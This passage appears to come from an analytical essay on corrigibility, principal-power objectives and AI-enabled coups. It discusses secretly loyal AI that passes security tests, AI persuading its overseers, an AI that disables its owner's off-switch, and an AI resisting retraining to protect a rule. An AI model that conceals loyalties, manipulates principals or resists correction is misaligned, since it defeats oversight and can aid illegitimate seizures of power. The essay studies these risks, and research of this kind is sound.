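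Finding one good principal isn't enough, because principals change. Suppose each principal has a 5% chance of being someone who would abuse the AI. If ten people hold the position in turn, the chance that at least one of them would abuse it is about 40%. When a harmless principal is replaced, the successor gets all the power the AI has gathered.

This is one reason to make the principal a group. Harms's group of five would act by consensus, and courts would settle their disputes. If all five must agree to an order, and each has an independent 5% chance of being an abuser, the chance that all five are abusers is about 1 in 3 million. But the members may not be independent. If there is a 2% chance that one faction picks the whole group, the overall risk of abuse is about 2%, and adding members hardly lowers it.

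Requiring consensus also lets one member block everything. If each of the five members has a 5% chance of being this obstructive, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them is. A sensible rule would require all five to agree before the AI acts but let any one of them stop it. An obstructive member could then waste the AI's abilities but couldn't do anything dangerous with them.

An AI that maximizes its principal's power would have a reason to reduce disagreement within such a panel, even though that disagreement protects outsiders. A group that often deadlocks can bring about few outcomes, so an AI scored on the group's power would gain if its members agreed more easily. If each of the five members backs a typical order with probability 80%, all five back it 33% of the time. If the AI raises each member's probability to 95%, all five agree 77% of the time. It might do this by giving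 them better information, but it might also steer them towards the same opinions. Harms's formula penalizes changing the principal's values, but this would not rule out persuading the members that the facts favour acting.

Making an institution the principal raises the question of who speaks for it. Harms jokes in the interview about someone typing "I am Sam Altman. Obey me." He expects a sophisticated AI to treat such a message as uncertain evidence of who is there. That may be enough to catch an impostor, but it helps less when a president gives an order, the supreme court forbids it, and both are who they claim to be. An AI that is corrigible to "the government" then has to decide which of them is the government, which is what people dispute during a coup.

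Harms also mentions that the principal could be all of humanity. The AI could then no longer treat users as outsiders it helps on someone else's behalf, and it would need a way to turn billions of conflicting wishes into one instruction. Heitzig and Potham attempt something similar with their formula, which produces an AI that sometimes disables its owner's off-switch.

### Coups that need fewer collaborators

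A ruler who gives an illegal order needs other people, such as soldiers and officials, to carry it out, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. This dependence restrains rulers even where the law doesn't, and obedient AI could remove it by doing the work instead.

As an invented example, suppose an attempt to seize power succeeds if people in at least 70% of the key posts carry out their orders, and each person has a 60% chance of doing so. With thousands of posts, the attempt almost certainly fails. Now suppose AI takes over some of the posts.

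| Posts held by AI | Orders carried out if the AI always obeys | Orders carried out if the AI always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 54% |
| 25% | 70% | 45% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% |

Once obedient AI holds more than a quarter of the posts, a coup attempt almost certainly succeeds, even though humans still hold most of the posts and are as reluctant to take part as before. If the AI refuses to take part, automation makes a coup harder, and with AI in more than 30% of the posts, the attempt would fail even if every human obeyed.

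Real people watch what others do, so their refusals are not independent and the threshold wouldn't be this sharp. AI copies are even less independent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that, in accidents, systems made up largely of humans are less likely to fail all at once, whereas many companies could fail together if they depend on the same few AI services. It cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The same holds for obedience, because someone who can retrain a widely used model can change what every copy will agree to do.

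In 2025, researchers at the research organization Forethought described three ways in which AI could enable a coup by a very small group, even in an established democracy. In the first, a head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader, as in the table. In the second, the head of an AI project builds systems that are secretly loyal to that person. For example, military robots could pass their security tests, enter service and later turn against the government that bought them. In the third, a few officials have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build power until they can take over.

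The secretly loyal robots are corrigible to their manufacturer, so the manufacturer is like an AI's principal and the army that buys them is like a user, whether or not the army knows it. The more reliably the robots obey the manufacturer, the worse this is for the army.

A few people could quickly gain exclusive access to the newest AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI systems do most of the research needed to build better AI systems, making progress extremely fast. Those with privileged or secret access to the newest systems could then threaten existing institutions, for instance by using AI to persuade key decision-makers. Wilbin quotes Harms's related remark that an AI might be able to hold one-to-one conversations with a billion people, which not even the most charismatic person can do.

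Persuasion and surveillance also weaken the checks that don't involve staff. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes elections as a way for the people to limit what a government can do, because a government that pursues the wrong goals loses office. A government can limit the people's options too, for instance by restricting free speech. The paper's term for what each side limits is "variety", which in control theory means roughly the number of different things a system can do, so it is close to the options that empowerment counts. A government with much better AI than the voters can limit their options more effectively than they can limit its options.

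None of this makes a coup inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The coup argument does explain why correction would fail, since the AI replaces the people who would have provided it. But the argument holds only if AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, including physical work, leaders manage to install it before anyone objects, and the AI in all those posts obeys the same person.

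### Losing influence without a plot

Coup scenarios involve someone who wants power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose power without anyone intending it, as human influence over the systems that run society gradually erodes. This could follow from current trends and incentives, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

The mechanism resembles the one behind coups. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 60 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would cost it more than half its income, so it has to listen to workers. If firms replace most of their staff with AI and wage taxes fall to 15 of every 100 units, the same strike costs the government a quarter as much. It then has less reason to listen, though it may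 still do so out of habit or conscience.

Workers could lose influence even if every AI were perfectly obedient. The owner of a small firm asks for lower costs, the AI suggests using AI instead of hiring, and the owner agrees because competitors are doing the same. Each owner can switch off their own AI, but that wouldn't restore the workers' influence, because the harm comes from what all the owners do together. An owner who tried would probably lose business to competitors.

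Giving everyone an AI that maximized its own principal's power might not prevent power from concentrating. Each AI would try to protect its owner's bargaining position, but the owners would still compete for many of the same resources, and those who started with better AI or more money would tend to win. An objective that counted everyone's power would come closer to addressing the problem, but someone would have to persuade the owners to use it.

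*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. This assumption matters because a slower loss gives people more time to notice it and vote for taxes, job guarantees or limits on automation. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that the loss is unavoidable, and they call for measures such as regulation, international coordination and research on strengthening human influence, but they think preventing it would take substantial effort.

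These scenarios need different things from the AI:

| Scenario | Who intends it | What the AI has to be like |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces staff with AI and orders a seizure of power | The leader | Obedient to the leader |
| A developer hides a loyalty in AI that a government buys | The developer | Obedient to the developer while seeming to obey the buyer |
| Officials use abilities that nobody else has | The officials | Obedient to whoever has access |
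| An AI makes its principal dominant before they ask | No human | Built to maximize the principal's power, with nothing to make it wait |
| Firms and governments gradually stop needing people | Nobody | Useful enough to replace people |

Only the fourth requires a principal-power objective, and the last doesn't require much obedience. Removing that objective would therefore leave most of the danger in place. But the objective would make the coups easier, because an AI pursuing it would already have done the preparatory work. A leader who would never have spent years organizing a plot might still take power if the AI had already gathered the money, influence and access needed to do it.

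### Checks from outside the AI

If an AI obeys the wrong people, one answer is to limit what they can do with it. The Forethought researchers recommended that developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit AI systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable systems with several parties. They also recommended that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose that in the invented example AI holds half the posts, but half of that AI comes from a provider whose models refuse the orders. The obedient AI carries out 25% of the orders and the reluctant humans another 30%, and the total of 55% is too low for the attempt to succeed.

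*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with the same problem between countries. The United States might acquire AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country, and a small lead could grow into a large one. Other countries, the third parties in this case, have no vote in American elections and could face devastating cyberattacks or expertly designed influence operations. Some people think the lead might also upset nuclear deterrence. Proposed ways to show restraint include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, using hardware to keep AIs from having certain capabilities, setting rules for internal use, and limiting war powers.

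Such rules bind the principal only if the principal can't quietly drop them. A country can write respect for sovereignty into its AI's specification and then delete it in a crisis, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Rules on internal use are also hard to enforce when the person they are meant to restrain appoints the enforcers.

Several reviewers of Harms's proposal hope instead for competition among AIs. One admires the proposal but said he still had doubts about excessive concentration of power. He could imagine a written constitution for AIs producing a better world if there were several powerful AIs and aligning them wasn't too hard. A blogger who defends corrigibility finds Harms's demand for one wise and incorruptible principal too strict, because he doesn't expect a single AI to conquer all the others. He thinks it would be enough if competent people who aren't villains ran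 most of the leading companies and negotiated a way to share power.

That would protect outsiders only while the companies stayed roughly equal in power, and only from actions the companies disagreed about. Three companies that shared power among themselves could still take it from everybody else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns against assuming that wide access is automatically safe, since it is unclear whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities once many people have them.

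### Rules that developers write for their models

The alternative is an AI that refuses some instructions. Harms's interviewer pointed out that AI companies, by and large, don't want models that obey anyone completely, and worried that adopting CAST would give them an "amoral superintelligence" that followed any instruction, however abhorrent. Harms agreed that people should definitely worry about this.

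Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asks Claude in the constitution it published in January 2026 to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic". To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognized as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping with the most extreme cases is among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the arguments for it.

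OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has less specific rules on this. The December 2025 edition rules out using the models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It also includes the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. These principles cover all of OpenAI's deployments, so they should also apply when its own staff use the models.

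Under these rules, the neighbour in the two-household example would probably still lose the units if the principal could take them legally. The rules concern extreme and illegitimate power, and most of the losses in the gridworlds and the dish calculations are far too small to count. An AI could also help with a coup without recognizing it. If a plotter gave one copy of a model the troop schedules, another the draft of a speech and a third the list of radio stations, each copy might see only an ordinary task. Human collaborators can be kept uninformed in the same way, but they talk to each other outside work and could discover the plan.

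The documents also don't show how the models behave. A developer can train a model on a rule without the model following it reliably, and can build a separate version for internal use. The rule against helping Anthropic itself concentrate power protects the public only if Anthropic keeps training its models to follow it.

### What a refusal costs

If an AI refuses one kind of order, a principal with sixteen policies to choose from loses less than a tenth of a bit of power by Turner's measure. The more serious drawback is that the AI now has something to protect from its principal.

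A commenter in a forum discussion of corrigibility imagined an AI that at first wants only what its supervisor wants. It learns how much she loves her best friend and gradually comes to care about the friend too. It then wonders what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt the friend, and resolves to help the supervisor with everything except that. The exception seems harmless because the situation will probably never arise, but the commenter concluded that the AI had stopped being corrigible.

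Another participant objected that any AI's goals might drift, so the story gave no special reason to doubt corrigibility. The first commenter agreed that drift was a general problem, but argued that small exceptions matter, using the example of an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants except cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. This AI looks more than 99.9% corrigible, because frogs hardly ever come up. Yet it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, because removing it would make the frogs less safe.

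A rule against seizing power, meant to protect democracy, has the same problem as the frog example. If the AI refuses an order to help seize power but accepts retraining, a would-be dictator who controls the training can remove the rule and give the order again. If the AI resists retraining to keep the rule, it is no longer corrigible, and its developers can't fix the rule if they got it wrong.

Anthropic chose the first option in its constitution for Claude. Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, still without resisting. This keeps the AI correctable. It also makes a coup slower and more visible, because the plotters have to retrain the model first, which takes time and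 staff. Protecting the public then depends on whether outsiders can see who is retraining the model and for what purpose.

Harms doubts that a mixture of corrigibility and ethics is stable. He thinks an AI trained for both could end up defending its crude version of ethics, perhaps by deceiving people in the name of doing good. He expects that whether this happens will depend on how the training weighs the two aims.

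The rule can also block lawful orders. Suppose a government gives an AI a million orders, ten of which are part of an illegitimate seizure of power. If the AI recognizes nine of the ten and wrongly refuses one in every thousand of the others, it blocks about 1,000 lawful orders to stop nine bad ones. Some of the 1,000 might be urgent, such as emergency measures during an epidemic, which can look much like a power grab. People can correct these errors, and the AI's view of what counts as legitimate, only if the AI accepts retraining.

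### Whether uncorrectable AI is worse

Harms's main reply to the whole argument is that an AI nobody can correct is more dangerous than one that obeys the wrong people. A superintelligence with subtly wrong goals might kill everyone, while a dictator with an obedient one is still human, probably wants other humans to exist and may change their mind. On this view, weakening corrigibility to protect third parties would be a mistake, because they would be among the first to suffer if control failed.

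Whether an AI should have a rule against helping anyone seize power depends on how much the rule reduces that risk and how much it raises others. Suppose it cuts the chance of a seizure from 5% to 1%, but raises the chance of an AI that nobody can correct from 2% to 3%. The rule is worth having unless an uncorrectable AI would be more than four times as bad as a seizure. Someone who expects an uncorrectable AI to cause extinction and a seizure to bring a few decades of dictatorship would reject the rule. But a ruler who no longer depends on soldiers or taxpayers may be much harder to remove than past dictators, and loyal AI could serve a chosen successor just as well. The extra risk might also be much less than a percentage point if the rule leaves the AI open to retraining.

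A human power grab and a takeover by misaligned AI may not be separate dangers. In a forum discussion of AI-enabled coups, one commenter argued that a human who attempts such a coup makes it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters have to trust the AI with the seizure and can't easily have humans oversee it, since most would object to the plot. Harms's interviewer was about as concerned about a human power grab as about misaligned AI, and thought that anyone pursuing corrigibility would also need to think hard about governance. Harms replied that both problems need solving.
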